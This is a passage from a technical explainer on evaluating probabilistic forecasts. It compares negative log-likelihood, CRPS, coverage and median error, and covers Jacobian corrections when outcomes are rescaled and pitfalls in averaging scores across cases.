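This argument doesn't require a bell curve. Du cautions that the example doesn't establish a general preference for wide or narrow forecasts, but *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the CRPS has one. When the forecast has the same shape as the true distribution and differs only in scale, the CRPS ranks the narrow forecast first, whatever the shape. For the NLL, the ranking depends on the shape. The wide forecast comes first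 for normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, among others, but the narrow one comes first for the inverse gamma, a skewed distribution with a heavy upper tail.

These results compare forecasts that are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions. Machete instead compared forecasts that differ from the true density by the same amounts but with opposite signs, and found that the CRPS doesn't distinguish between them, because it squares the difference between the forecast and the true distribution, which removes the sign. The two findings are compatible because they define "equal errors in opposite directions" differently.

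Buchweitz and colleagues found the expected pattern in real forecasts. Among ten leading models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete ranked sixth by NLL and second by CRPS, while OliverWyman-Navigator ranked fourth by NLL and eighth by CRPS. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high by NLL as by CRPS, and those with relatively narrow ones generally ranked at least as high by CRPS as by NLL. The same was true in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, where entrants forecast retail sales. Selecting models by CRPS alone therefore risks choosing overconfident ones, and selecting by NLL alone risks choosing overcautious ones.

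In the COVID-19 data, forecasts shifted down by one unit also had a better average NLL than forecasts shifted up by one unit, while the CRPS scored both shifts alike. Buchweitz and colleagues attribute the difference in NLL to the skew of the forecasts. A forecast of deaths typically has a steep lower side and a long upper tail, so an upward shift leaves low outcomes with very little density.

Rankings also change between scores when models differ in more than the width of their forecasts. In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) tested models that predict one column of a data table from the others, using 101 datasets from fields such as finance and physics. The order of the models depended on the score, and some that did well on point errors ranked lower on scores of the whole distribution. The paper also cites a study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the rankings by Brier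 score and by logarithmic score had a correlation of only 0.15.

### A better NLL with worse point forecasts

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) presents two constructed examples in which the model with the better NLL makes worse point forecasts, as measured by the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the forecast's mean. The forecasts were symmetric, so the mean was also the median.

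In the first example, they drew 100,000 inputs evenly between 0 and 25. Each outcome equalled its input plus noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1. This distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. They then fitted two straight-line models by maximum likelihood and tested them on 395,000 new observations.

| Model | What was wrong | NLL, in nats | RMSE |
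|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, line through 0 | Shape of the noise | 1.420 | 1.000 |
| Laplace noise, line through 0.45 | Position of the line | 1.389 | 1.025 |

The Laplace model had the right noise, but the researchers forced its line to start at 0.45 instead of 0. The fitted slope could only partly compensate, so the line was too high for small inputs and too low for large ones. The score differences are not due to chance, since the standard error of each NLL was 0.002 and the 95% confidence intervals for the two RMSEs did not overlap.

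A model with the right line and the right noise would have an expected NLL of 1.347. The normal model's wrong noise and the Laplace model's wrong line added about 0.073 and 0.042 nats to that, respectively. RMSE depends only on the line, so it penalizes only the Laplace model. The normal model is the better choice for predicting the expected outcome for each input, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the chance of an extreme outcome, because it puts the chance of landing more than 4 units from the line at 0.006%, when the true figure is 0.35%.

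The second example used Gaussian processes, which fit a flexible curve and give a bell-shaped distribution around it at each input. The 100 training outcomes followed a sine wave plus noise with a variance of 0.1. One model assumed a repeating pattern and recovered the wave well, but the researchers fixed its noise variance at 1.6, 16 times too large. The other model could estimate the noise variance, but it assumed a smooth curve with no repetition, and its predictions missed the wave and flattened towards zero. Its RMSE was 0.737, compared with 0.355 for the repeating model, but its NLL was substantially better.

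Because the repeating model's stated noise variance was 1.6, its NLL was at least 1.15 nats even when the outcome landed exactly on its predicted curve. A model with the right curve and the right noise would average 0.27 nats. Letting the repeating model estimate its noise would be an obvious fix. The straight-line example has no such fix, because both models had already fitted all their free parameters. More data would not help there either, because each model's remaining error came from its assumptions.

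### Whether the centre or the width improved

An improvement in NLL can come from a better centre, a more realistic width or a better shape, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of a 2016 study in which Gal and Ghahramani compared Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network, with two older ways of estimating uncertainty. Dropout had a better or comparable NLL on all ten datasets, but it also had a lower RMSE on nine of them. Its better NLL may therefore have come from more accurate predictions instead of better estimates of uncertainty. Many later papers used the same ten datasets and the same two scores.

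A simple baseline helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model gives the same normal width to every case. The best standard deviation it can state is its own RMSE, and its average NLL is then

1.419 + ln(RMSE)

Reducing the RMSE by 10% lowers this baseline by 0.105 nats, even if the model provides no information about which cases are more uncertain. An analyst can subtract the baseline from the model's NLL to see how much its varying widths and the shape of its distribution contribute. In the straight-line example, the normal model's NLL of 1.420 is almost exactly at its baseline. The Laplace model's baseline is 1.444, and the shape of its noise distribution improved its NLL by 0.055 nats, more than offsetting the 0.025 nats it lost through its higher RMSE. The baseline is slightly too low because it sets the width using the test outcomes.

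Another check is to exchange the widths of two models and score them again. The table does this for the uninformed and overconfident forecasters.

| Centre | NLL with standard deviation of 0.5 | NLL with standard deviation of 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.226 | 1.516 |
| 0 | 4.226 | 1.766 |

The uninformed forecaster's original score is at the bottom right and the overconfident forecaster's is at the top left. With either width, a forecast centred on X scores better than one centred on 0. The uninformed forecaster therefore leads on the NLL entirely because of his width. A forecast with the overconfident forecaster's centre and the uninformed forecaster's width scores better than both originals.

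The width of a prediction interval combines the noise in individual outcomes with the model's uncertainty about its own curve. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that too little of one can offset too much of the other, so the total width can be realistic even when both parts are wrong. In another experiment, Deshpande and colleagues generated 100 observations around a line with a slope of 1, then fitted a model that assumed too little noise. A standard Bayesian calculation gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. When they artificially inflated the uncertainty about the line, the NLL on new data improved because the inflation made up for the missing noise. The version with the best NLL gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero. An analyst who selected it would get better forecasts of outcomes but could no longer conclude that the input and the outcome were related.

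### Whether nearby probability should count

Du's main example against the CRPS uses two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. The same problem can arise with the shop's sales. Forecaster A expects either about $300,000 or about $700,000, depending on whether the council closes the street. Forecaster B expects either about $500,000 or about $900,000. Both consider their two cases equally likely and give each hump a standard deviation of $40,000. Sales come to $500,000.

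| Forecaster | NLL, in nats | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| A: $300,000 or $700,000 | 17.1 | $88,700 |
| B: $500,000 or $900,000 | 5.3 | $104,700 |

A's density at the outcome is about 130,000 times lower than B's, but A has the better CRPS. B's lower hump is $200,000 closer to the outcome than A's, and its upper hump is $200,000 farther away. These differences nearly cancel, so the spread within B's lower hump is enough to give A the better score. Du calls a score "implausible" if such a reversal can happen no matter how large the ratio of densities is, and shows that the CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score are all implausible.

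The example also challenges the claim that the CRPS rewards probability near the outcome. According to Du, the claim goes back to a proof by Staël von Holstein, who used a restrictive definition of distance and noted that the result fails under another definition. The CRPS always improves when a forecaster moves probability closer to the outcome without crossing it. When some probability moves closer and some moves farther away, as in the change from A to B, the score can improve or worsen depending on the amounts.

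Averaging over many cases removes much of the problem. If sales really follow B's distribution, they will land near $900,000 about as often as near $500,000. At $900,000, A's CRPS is $288,700 and B's is still $104,700, so B's average is well below A's. Du describes a case in which averaging doesn't help, where sales are always close to $500,000 but the modeller can only move a two-humped forecast up or down. Minimizing the CRPS puts the gap between the humps at $500,000, so the forecast has almost no density there, while minimizing the NLL puts one of the humps at $500,000.

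Neither choice is clearly wrong. The forecast with the best CRPS has a median of $500,000, the right amount of stock for an owner who orders the median amount. The forecast with the best NLL has a median of $300,000 or $700,000 but is far better for someone betting on whether sales will be between $450,000 and $550,000.

Kohonen and Suomela argued for scores that are sensitive to distance after competing in the machine learning contest described in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006). They argued that a proper score only guarantees that the true distribution wins, and in practice no competitor has it. According to Deshpande and colleagues, they also objected to local scores because a forecaster can make the NLL arbitrarily good by placing very narrow spikes on values that occur repeatedly. Such spikes hardly change the CRPS, because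 moving a little probability a short distance hardly changes the cumulative curve.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from forecasts with several peaks. *Forecasting under model uncertainty* (2018) uses a model that switches between hidden states, so its forecasts tend to have this shape. The paper gives this as a reason to want a score that is sensitive to distance and turns to the CRPS, whereas Du's objection is strongest for such forecasts. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of how far ahead Airbnb guests book, also prefers the CRPS, but because it doesn't "blow up" when a model gave an observed outcome a low probability.

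One compromise is the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which *ScoringBench* includes. It adds up NLLs over all thresholds, where the CRPS adds up Brier scores. It takes distance into account but severely penalizes near-certainty on the wrong side of a threshold. In the example with three forecasters, its expected values are 1.81 for the ideal forecaster, 2.46 for the overconfident one and 2.55 for the uninformed one. The two flawed forecasters get almost the same score, whereas the NLL and the CRPS each separate them clearly.

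### Diagnosing a model from its scores

The measures are sensitive to different faults, so a disagreement between them can help identify the fault. The table compares a model with a rival on the same cases.

| Pattern | Likely fault of the model | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same median error, low coverage, much worse NLL, slightly worse CRPS | Distributions too narrow | Widen them and score again |
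| Same median error, high coverage, worse NLL and CRPS | Distributions too wide | Narrow them and score again |
| Correct coverage, worse median error, NLL and CRPS | Missing information that the rival uses | Compare the inputs of the two models |
| Same median error, correct average coverage, worse NLL and CRPS | Widths that don't follow the difficulty of the case | Compute coverage for separate groups |
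| Worse median error, better NLL | Worse centre, but better width or shape | Exchange the widths |
| Better median error and CRPS, NLL worse because of a few cases | Tails too thin, or faulty data | Inspect the largest differences |

Rescaling distinguishes the first fault from the third in the earlier example. Doubling the overconfident forecaster's standard deviation makes her forecasts the same as the ideal forecaster's. No rescaling improves the uninformed forecaster's expected scores, because his width is already the best for a forecast centred on 0, so he can improve only by looking up X. With real data, the analyst should choose the scaling factor on one set of cases and test it on another.

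Median error and average coverage can both look good even when a forecaster's interval widths don't follow the difficulty of the case. The owner who reported the same interval in quiet months and tourist months had the lowest possible median error and 90% average coverage. If her forecasts are bell curves whose width matches that interval, her expected NLL is 0.26 nats higher than that of someone who adjusts the width to the season, and her expected CRPS is about 7% higher.

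Correcting coverage doesn't always improve the proper scores as much as it did on FermiEval. Landsgesell and colleagues applied a conformal method to TabICLv2, a model already trained for a low CRPS, and found no improvement in the interval score or the other proper scores.

These patterns are only suggestive. A model's forecasts can be too narrow for some cases and badly centred for others, and small differences in any column may be due to chance. The case-by-case differences in score show whether a conflict holds across the data or comes from a handful of outcomes.

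### Letting the intended use decide

If two flawed models remain and neither can be fixed, the choice between them depends on what the user will do with the forecast. For a shop that sets its stock at a particular quantile, the expected cost is proportional to the quantile loss at that quantile. The table gives this loss for the three forecasters.

| Quantile | Ideal | Uninformed | Overconfident |
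|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.564 | 0.399 |
| 90% | 0.175 | 0.248 | 0.222 |
| 95% | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.157 |
| 99% | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.072 |

A shop that stocks to its median or its 90% quantile does better with the overconfident forecaster. One that stocks to the 95% quantile does slightly better with the uninformed forecaster, and at the 99% quantile he roughly halves the cost. The CRPS averages over all quantile levels, and the overconfident forecaster does better at most of them, so she has the better CRPS. A user with one known decision can score the relevant quantile directly instead.

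The NLL is the score that matters to a gambler. Du notes that a bookmaker who sets fair odds from the forecast with the better CRPS can expect to lose money to a gambler whose forecast has the better NLL. If the bookmaker used the overconfident forecasts and the gambler spread all her money according to the uninformed ones, her money would grow by about 58% per bet in the long run. The NLL also suits insurers and safety engineers, who have to tell rare events from extremely rare ones.

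Machete recommends choosing a score that favours the less harmful kind of error. For droughts in the UK, this is the NLL, because water companies that underestimate the risk may fail to restrict use in time. For inflation, Machete recommends the spherical score because exaggerating the chance of extreme inflation could set off panic buying, and this score tends to rank forecasts with too little uncertainty above those with too much. The inflation example is less convincing, because a central bank that selected its forecasts this way would also give the officials who set interest rates forecasts that understate the risk. The bank could instead avoid panic by changing how it communicates an accurate forecast.

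Often a forecast has many users, and nobody knows all the decisions they will base on it. Du recommends always including the NLL when evaluating such a forecast. Landsgesell and colleagues recommend reporting a range of proper scores. They also want evaluators to announce the scoring rule in advance, since a forecaster with limited data has to decide whether to concentrate on the centre or the tails of the distribution. Announcing it also prevents evaluators from picking the score that puts a favoured model first after seeing conflicting rankings.

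## Changing the units or the scale of the outcome

The comparisons so far involved models that forecast the same outcome in the same unit, but published scores often involve different units or scales. For example, one team may forecast sales in dollars, another in thousands of dollars, and a third may forecast the logarithm of sales. Their coverage figures are still comparable, but their NLLs are not until someone converts them to a common scale. The CRPS can rank the same two forecasts differently on different scales.

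### How a density changes with the scale

Suppose an analyst replaces the outcome y with x = φ(y), where φ is a smooth function that never sends two values to the same place. Take a tiny range of width w around y. Its probability is about f(y)·w, where f is the forecast's density. On the new scale the range has a width of |φ′(y)|·w, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The chance that the outcome lands in the range is the same as before, so the new density g satisfies

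g(x)·|φ′(y)|·w = f(y)·w

and therefore g(x) = f(y)/|φ′(y)|. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

NLL on the new scale = NLL on the old scale + ln |φ′(y)|

Statisticians call |φ′(y)| the Jacobian and the added term the Jacobian correction.

Changing only the unit gives x = cy. The slope is c everywhere, so every NLL rises by ln c. Suppose a normal forecast has a standard deviation of $2,000 and the outcome is exactly at its centre. In thousands of dollars, the standard deviation is 2 and the NLL is 0.919 + ln 2 = 1.612 nats. In dollars, the NLL is 0.919 + ln 2,000 = 8.520 nats, and in millions of dollars it is −5.296 nats. Adding a constant to the outcome doesn't change the NLL, because the slope is then 1. Converting a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore adds only ln 1.8, or 0.588 nats, since the 32-degree shift has no effect.

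### Signs, percentages and shared tables

The sign of a density's NLL has no meaning, because a change of unit can reverse it.

Probabilities of categories are easier to interpret than densities because they don't depend on a unit. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, describes a model for data with 22 categories whose NLL was about 461 nats per observation. A forecaster who gives every category the same probability scores ln 22, or 3.1 nats, so the code had to be wrong. After a correction, the model scored about 2.3 nats. Readers can't check a density's score this way unless they know how the modeller scaled the data.

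Percentage improvements in a density's NLL are equally meaningless. Shchur, Biloš and Günnemann (2019), in *Intensity-Free Learning of Temporal Point Processes*, compared models that predict the time until the next event in a sequence. On data about students' actions in an online course, the paper's best models scored 6.03 nats and an older neural network scored 10.65, so the best models' NLL was 43% lower. If all the times were multiplied by 1,000, the scores would be 12.94 and 17.56, a reduction of only 26%. If the times were divided by 1,000, the scores would be −0.88 and 3.74, and a percentage would make no sense. The gap is 4.62 nats in every case. The ratio that Roulston and Smith use to judge a forecast against the historical record avoids this problem because it compares probabilities of categories.

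Shchur and colleagues recognized this and plotted only the difference in score between each model and one of their own. The formula in their appendix mistakenly adds the logarithm of the scaling factor to the log-likelihood instead of subtracting it, but their conclusion is correct. Readers also can't tell from the absolute scores which dataset was harder to predict. The best NLL was −2.88 for song plays and 14.44 for badges earned on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, but rescaling the times in either dataset would change that gap.

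Copying NLLs from several papers into one table is riskier still. Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle (2026), in *Flexible Intensities Matter*, also tested models on Stack Overflow data. Two of their models scored about 2.4 nats per event, even though they predicted the type of badge as well as the time. These scores can't be compared directly with the 14.44 from 2019, because the two papers used different time units and prepared the data differently. If they were comparable, the gap of 12 nats would mean that the newer models gave the outcomes more than 150,000 times as much density. A switch from days to seconds alone would add 11.4 nats.

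Event-time papers also differ in what they include in the likelihood. Mehrtens and colleagues trained their models on the likelihood of the whole sequence, including the first event and the period without events after the last one. They left both out when computing test scores, to allow comparison with EasyTPP, an earlier benchmark that omits them.

An unexpected gap between two NLLs can have causes other than units. When Mehrtens and colleagues ran a model called SAHP on Stack Overflow, its NLL was 8.23 in the EasyTPP software and 2.36 in their own. A second model, THP, scored 2.54 in EasyTPP and 2.40 in theirs. A change of unit would have shifted both models' scores by the same amount, so it can't explain the result for SAHP. Mehrtens and colleagues point to unstable training as the cause.

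### Converting scores to a common scale

Modellers often standardize the outcome before fitting, subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s. The slope of this transformation is 1/s, so the NLL on the original scale is the standardized NLL plus ln s. If house prices in thousands of dollars have a standard deviation of 90, the correction is 4.50 nats. When a model predicts several quantities jointly, each adds its own correction. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the Bayesian evidence with normalizing flows* (2024) therefore divides the density by the product of all the standard deviations, which adds the sum of their logarithms to the NLL.

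The correction has to use the value of s that the modeller divided by, which usually comes from the training data. Two papers that both standardized their outcomes may have used different values of s, for example because they split the data differently. A 3% difference in s shifts the NLL by 0.03 nats, which is about as large as the gap between the normal and Laplace models in the straight-line example by Deshpande and colleagues.

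In its experiments on standard regression datasets, *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) normalized the outcomes for training but converted the predictions back to the original scale before computing the NLL. This conversion was essential because the paper compared its results with scores reported in earlier papers. Otherwise, its method's scores would have been off by ln s on every dataset, in the method's favor where s was above 1 and against it where s was below 1.

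The table gives the correction for common transformations. Each mean is over the test outcomes, and all values are in nats.

| Scale on which the model was scored | Add this to get the NLL of y |
|---|---|
| y in thousands, wanted in single units | ln 1,000 = 6.908 |
| (y − m)/s | ln s |
| (y − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) | ln(maximum − minimum) |
| ln y | Mean of ln y |
| log₁₀ y | Mean of ln y, plus 0.834 |
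| ln(1 + y) | Mean of ln(1 + y) |
| √y | Half the mean of ln y, plus 0.693 |
| (ln y − m)/s | Mean of ln y, plus ln s |

The first three corrections depend only on the constants the modeller used. The others also depend on the outcomes, so applying them to a paper's average NLL requires the test data or the relevant mean.

### Models of y and models of log y

Analysts often model the logarithm of a positive quantity such as sales, because errors tend to grow with its size. The slope of ln y is 1/y, so the correction for each case is ln y.

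Suppose the shop owner compares two models over four months. Model A forecasts sales in thousands of dollars with a bell curve centred on 500 and a standard deviation of 80. Model B forecasts the natural logarithm of sales with a bell curve centred on ln 500 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Sales, in thousands | NLL of A | NLL of B on the log scale | Correction, ln y | Corrected NLL of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
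| 400 | 6.08 | −0.01 | 5.99 | 5.98 |
| 450 | 5.50 | −0.22 | 6.11 | 5.89 |
| 550 | 5.50 | −0.23 | 6.31 | 6.08 |
| 600 | 6.08 | −0.10 | 6.40 | 6.30 |
| **Average** | **5.79** | **−0.14** | **6.20** | **6.06** |

B appears to beat A by 5.93 nats per month on the raw numbers, but A is ahead by 0.27 after the correction. B's forecasts are too wide, since its typical error on the log scale is only 0.16. The raw comparison hides this because the log scale gives B an advantage of 6.20 nats. B would still have looked better than A in the raw comparison with a standard deviation of 10 on the log scale, which would make sales of $23 million about as plausible as sales of $11,000.

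The same error affects comparisons by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total NLL on the data used for fitting, plus twice the number of fitted parameters. In a mailing-list message, Cole (2019, *R-sig-mixed-models Digest, Vol 147, Issue 14*) gave an example with 100 random counts from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5. A Poisson model, the correct one for these data, had an AIC of 422.9. A normal model for the logarithm of the counts had an AIC of 128.1 and seemed far better. Correcting the log model's AIC adds twice the sum of the log counts, or 308.1. This raises it to 436.2, which is 13.3 higher than the Poisson model's AIC and therefore worse.

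That margin is approximate, because the log model gives a density and the Poisson model gives a probability for each whole number. Vehtari advises against comparing the two directly and recommends first computing the continuous model's probability for an interval around each count.

Cole was replying to a discussion in which a user had fitted a normal model to the base-10 logarithm of counts from a real dataset and obtained an AIC of 2,068. Models for the counts themselves had AICs of more than 8,000, and the user asked which to choose. Another member replied that the two kinds of model can't be compared. Cole pointed out that they can if the analyst includes the Jacobian, as Box and Cox had explained in 1964 and Akaike in 1978. But the user had also replaced counts of zero with 0.1 before taking logarithms, so the two models were not forecasting the same outcomes. No Jacobian correction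 can fix that, because a model of the logarithm gives no probability to zero.

R's standard software makes this confusion easy. R-bloggers' *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R* explains that the standard AIC function, applied to a model of the logarithm, leaves out the sum of the logarithms. Ripley (2006), in *comparing AIC values of models with transformed, untransformed, and weighted variables*, had already warned R users to add it. At least two R packages now have functions that do so, one by Cole and the other documented under *logLik_lnorm*. The comparison functions in rstanarm and brms instead check that both models used exactly the same outcomes, according to Vehtari.

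An analyst can test a correction by fitting one model in two forms. The tutorial *LOO-CV on transformed data* fits a log-normal model to y and the equivalent normal model to ln y. The parameter estimates agree, but the raw scores differ because the densities are on different scales. Once the analyst adds the correction, the scores should agree too, apart from small computational errors.

### Why differences in NLL survive

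The correction ln |φ′(y)| depends on the outcome and the transformation but not on the forecast. If two models forecast the same outcome, both receive the same correction, and it cancels when the analyst subtracts one NLL from the other:

[NLL₁ + ln |φ′(y)|] − [NLL₂ + ln |φ′(y)|] = NLL₁ − NLL₂

Du uses this result to argue for the NLL. Engineers often observe one quantity but care about another, such as wind power, which Du takes to be the cube of wind speed. The slope of the cube is 3y², so converting a forecast from speed to power adds 5.70 nats to its NLL when the wind speed is 10 and 4.32 nats when it is 5. This correction varies from case to case but is the same for both models in each case, so the average difference between their scores and its paired standard error don't change.

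The result holds only if the transformation is one-to-one. A real turbine's output stays constant above a certain wind speed, so a forecaster who can tell a strong wind from a very strong one can forecast speed better, but not power. The analyst must also transform the forecast itself. If the forecast consists of samples and the analyst smooths them separately on each scale, the two densities will not be exact transformations of each other, and the difference between models can change.

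### How the CRPS and median error can change their ranking

The CRPS and median error are in the units of the outcome, so changing the unit multiplies them by the conversion factor. Converting thousands of dollars to dollars, for example, multiplies every model's score by 1,000. The models' rankings and the percentage differences between them stay the same, whereas percentage differences in the NLL can change. Kleen (2024), in *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts*, shows that all commonly used scores for predictive distributions are robust to rescaling the data in this way. However, multiplying different quantities by different factors can change how the models rank on average score.

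A nonlinear transformation can reverse the ranking of two forecasters by median error, even for a single outcome. Suppose forecaster A's median for the wind speed is 8, forecaster B's is 13, and the speed turns out to be 11. B is closer, with an error of 2 compared with 3. If we score wind power instead, taking it as the cube of the speed, the medians are 512 and 2,197 and the outcome is 1,331. A is now closer, with an error of 819 compared with 866.

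Du found the same kind of reversal in the CRPS. The example uses two forecasts of wind speed with the same two-humped shape, one centred on a lower speed (A) and the other on a higher speed (B). When the CRPS is computed on wind speed, A scores better if the speed is below 11.5 and B scores better if it is above. When the same forecasts are converted to power, the dividing line moves up to a power of 1,700, which corresponds to a speed of 11.935. For any speed between 11.5 and 11.935, the CRPS therefore favours B on speed and A on power. (Du's text states these two preferences the other way round, but the thresholds imply this order.)

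The reason becomes clear from the formula for the CRPS as an integral over thresholds. Let F be the forecast's cumulative curve for wind speed. For an increasing transformation φ, substituting φ(t) for the threshold gives

CRPS on the new scale = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² φ′(t) dt

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome is at or below t and 0 otherwise. On the original scale, every threshold has the same weight. On the new scale, its weight is the slope φ′(t). For the cube, a threshold of 12 gets four times the weight of a threshold of 6. B placed more probability on high speeds, where the cube stretches the scale most, so its errors there count for more.

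Du concludes that a score whose ranking of forecasts can change in this way is of questionable use for decision support. But the formula suggests a more favourable reading, since the CRPS on power is a weighted CRPS on speed, and both are proper. An electricity company that pays a penalty for each unit of error in its power forecast should give more weight to high winds, where a small error in speed means a large error in power. The NLL ranks the forecasts identically on both scales because it does not account for such costs. An evaluator who uses the CRPS should choose the scale on which users bear their losses before seeing the results.

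Interval coverage doesn't change when the outcome is put on a new scale by an increasing transformation. The median of the new distribution is the transformed median, and the same holds for every other quantile, so an outcome lies inside an interval on the old scale exactly when it lies inside the transformed interval on the new one. The mean of the new distribution, however, is generally not the transformed mean. If power is the cube of wind speed, and the speed is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the mean speed is 10 and its cube is 1,000, but the mean power is 1,750. An analyst who wants to score the mean on the new scale has to compute it again from the whole distribution.

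### Errors in the recorded outcome

Rescaling applies to every outcome equally, whereas a recording error affects only some outcomes and can change the ranking under any score. Kleen shows that gross measurement error affects the ranking by CRPS less than the ranking by NLL. He supplements the theory with simulations modelled on financial volatility and on US economic growth, whose official figures are often revised, and with an application to S&P 100 stocks.

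*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) helps explain this by showing that the NLL is more sensitive to outliers than the CRPS under a normal forecast. An outlier decided an earlier comparison by NLL, but not by CRPS, and it could just as well have been a typing mistake.

The CRPS still has no upper limit, so it is not robust in Bolin and Wallin's strict sense. Suppose a clerk enters one month's sales as 560,000 in a file kept in thousands of dollars. Under the owner's bell curve, that month's NLL is about 15.7 million nats. Its CRPS is about $559 million, when her average CRPS should be about $56,000. Both scores would be useless until someone corrected the entry.

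Bolin and Wallin also note that the CRPS can be more sensitive than the NLL to outcomes far from the forecast's centre. For a Student's t forecast with 4 degrees of freedom, moving the outcome from 10 to 100 units from the centre raises the NLL from 9.1 to 20.5 nats but multiplies the CRPS by more than ten. Evaluators who expect data errors should therefore check the largest scores under both measures.

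### Which scores depend on the scale

The table assumes that the analyst transforms the forecasts and the outcomes together, and that every case uses the same transformation.

| Measure | Change of unit (y becomes cy, with c above 0) | Nonlinear increasing transformation φ |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of one model | Rises by ln c | Changes by ln φ′(y), which varies between cases |
| Difference in NLL between two models | Unchanged | Unchanged |
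| Median error | Multiplied by c; same ranking | Changes; ranking can reverse |
| CRPS | Multiplied by c; same ranking | Changes; ranking can reverse |
| Coverage | Unchanged | Unchanged |

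## Averaging scores over quantities of very different size

A food wholesaler forecasts weekly sales of saffron, about 20 kg, and flour, about 2 million kg. Sales of each product follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one fifth of the mean, so 4 kg for saffron and 400,000 kg for flour. Model A's forecast is exactly right for saffron, but its standard deviation for flour is 20% too large. Model B's forecast is exactly right for flour, but its standard deviation for saffron is ten times too large, which implies a 31% chance of negative sales. The table gives the expected scores.

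| Score | Saffron | Flour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS of A, in kg | 2.26 | 227,723 | 113,863 |
| CRPS of B, in kg | 9.51 | 225,676 | 112,843 |
| NLL of A, in nats | 2.81 | 14.35 | 8.58 |
| NLL of B, in nats | 4.61 | 14.32 | 9.47 |

Model B has the better average CRPS because its flour score is 0.9% lower. Its saffron forecasts are nearly useless, but they add only 7 kg to a total of more than 225,000 kg. If the wholesaler recorded flour in millions of kilograms and saffron in kilograms, the saffron scores would make up most of the average, and the same forecasts would give Model A the better result.

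Average absolute error has the same weakness. Even the best forecast of flour is off by 319,000 kg on average. A model that always forecast zero saffron would add about 8 kg to its average error over the two products. A model with perfect saffron forecasts but 0.01% larger errors on flour would add 16 kg, so it would score worse. Coverage doesn't have this problem, because every case counts equally as a hit or a miss.

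A's wrong width for flour adds 0.03 nats to its NLL, and B's wrong width for saffron adds 1.81. Both increases depend only on the ratio of the stated to the true standard deviation, not on the product's scale. But the level of each product's NLL still depends on its unit. In kilograms, flour scores 14.3 nats and saffron 2.8 even under perfect forecasts, so a model that skipped flour would get a much lower average without being any better. Evaluators can avoid this by averaging the differences between models over the same cases.

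### More weight for uncertain cases

Uneven weighting can also arise within a single series. The shop owner's sales had a standard deviation of $50,000 in quiet months and $150,000 in tourist months. Suppose two models make perfect forecasts except that the first uses half the true standard deviation in tourist months and the second uses 40% of the true standard deviation in quiet months. The second model's error is proportionally larger and adds more to the NLL in the affected months, 1.71 nats compared with 0.81. But it adds $3,500 to the CRPS in those months, compared with $6,900 for the first model's error. The first model therefore has the better NLL, while the second has the better CRPS.

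*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* gives a name to the property that the NLL has and the CRPS lacks. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, and a forecaster's centre and width are each wrong by a small multiple t of σ. Her expected score is then worse than a perfect forecaster's by about

s·t²

where s depends on the score and on the direction of the error. The score is locally scale invariant if s doesn't depend on σ. For the NLL, it doesn't. For the CRPS and absolute error, s is proportional to σ, and for squared error it is proportional to σ². Bolin and Wallin don't ask for the score itself to stay the same when σ changes, because such a score would have to ignore sharpness.

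Their first example has two outcomes drawn from bell curves with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Forecasting half the true standard deviation adds 0.005 to the expected CRPS for the first outcome and 0.046 for the second, but it adds 0.807 nats to the expected NLL for either one. They warn that this matters for maps built from scattered measuring stations. If an analyst tests a model by predicting each station from the others, the isolated stations have the most uncertain predictions, so those stations count most in the average CRPS.

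The uneven weights also mean that it takes more data to identify the right model with the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 steps in which the standard deviation of the outcome kept changing, often by a factor of 20 or more. They counted how often the correct model had a better average score than models whose stated widths were too large or too small. This happened considerably less often with the CRPS than with the NLL.

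They propose a scaled CRPS that is proper and locally scale invariant. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. The first term divides the distance from the outcome by the spread of the forecast, so a forecaster who warned of large errors pays less for one. The second term charges her for that spread. For the owner's forecast and sales of $600,000, the two distances are $116,700 and $112,800. In thousands of dollars, her score is 1.03 + 2.36 = 3.40. A change of unit adds the same constant to every model's score, as it does for the NLL, but an analyst can compute the scaled CRPS from samples without estimating a density.

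To see why it is proper, write e(P) for the average distance between two draws from the forecast P, and e(Q) for the same distance under the true distribution Q. The average distance between a draw from P and a draw from Q is at least ½[e(P) + e(Q)]. The expected score is therefore at least

½ + e(Q)/(2e(P)) + ½ ln e(P)

This expression is smallest when e(P) = e(Q). Its value is then 1 + ½ ln e(Q), the score an honest forecaster expects.

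In another of their examples, two models each forecast two quantities with bell curves. The outcomes are 0 and 0.5.

| Model | First forecast: centre, width | Second forecast: centre, width | Average CRPS | Average NLL | Average scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.01 | 5, 0.8 | 2.02 | 6.42 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1 | 4.9, 0.85 | 1.97 | 6.38 | 2.09 |

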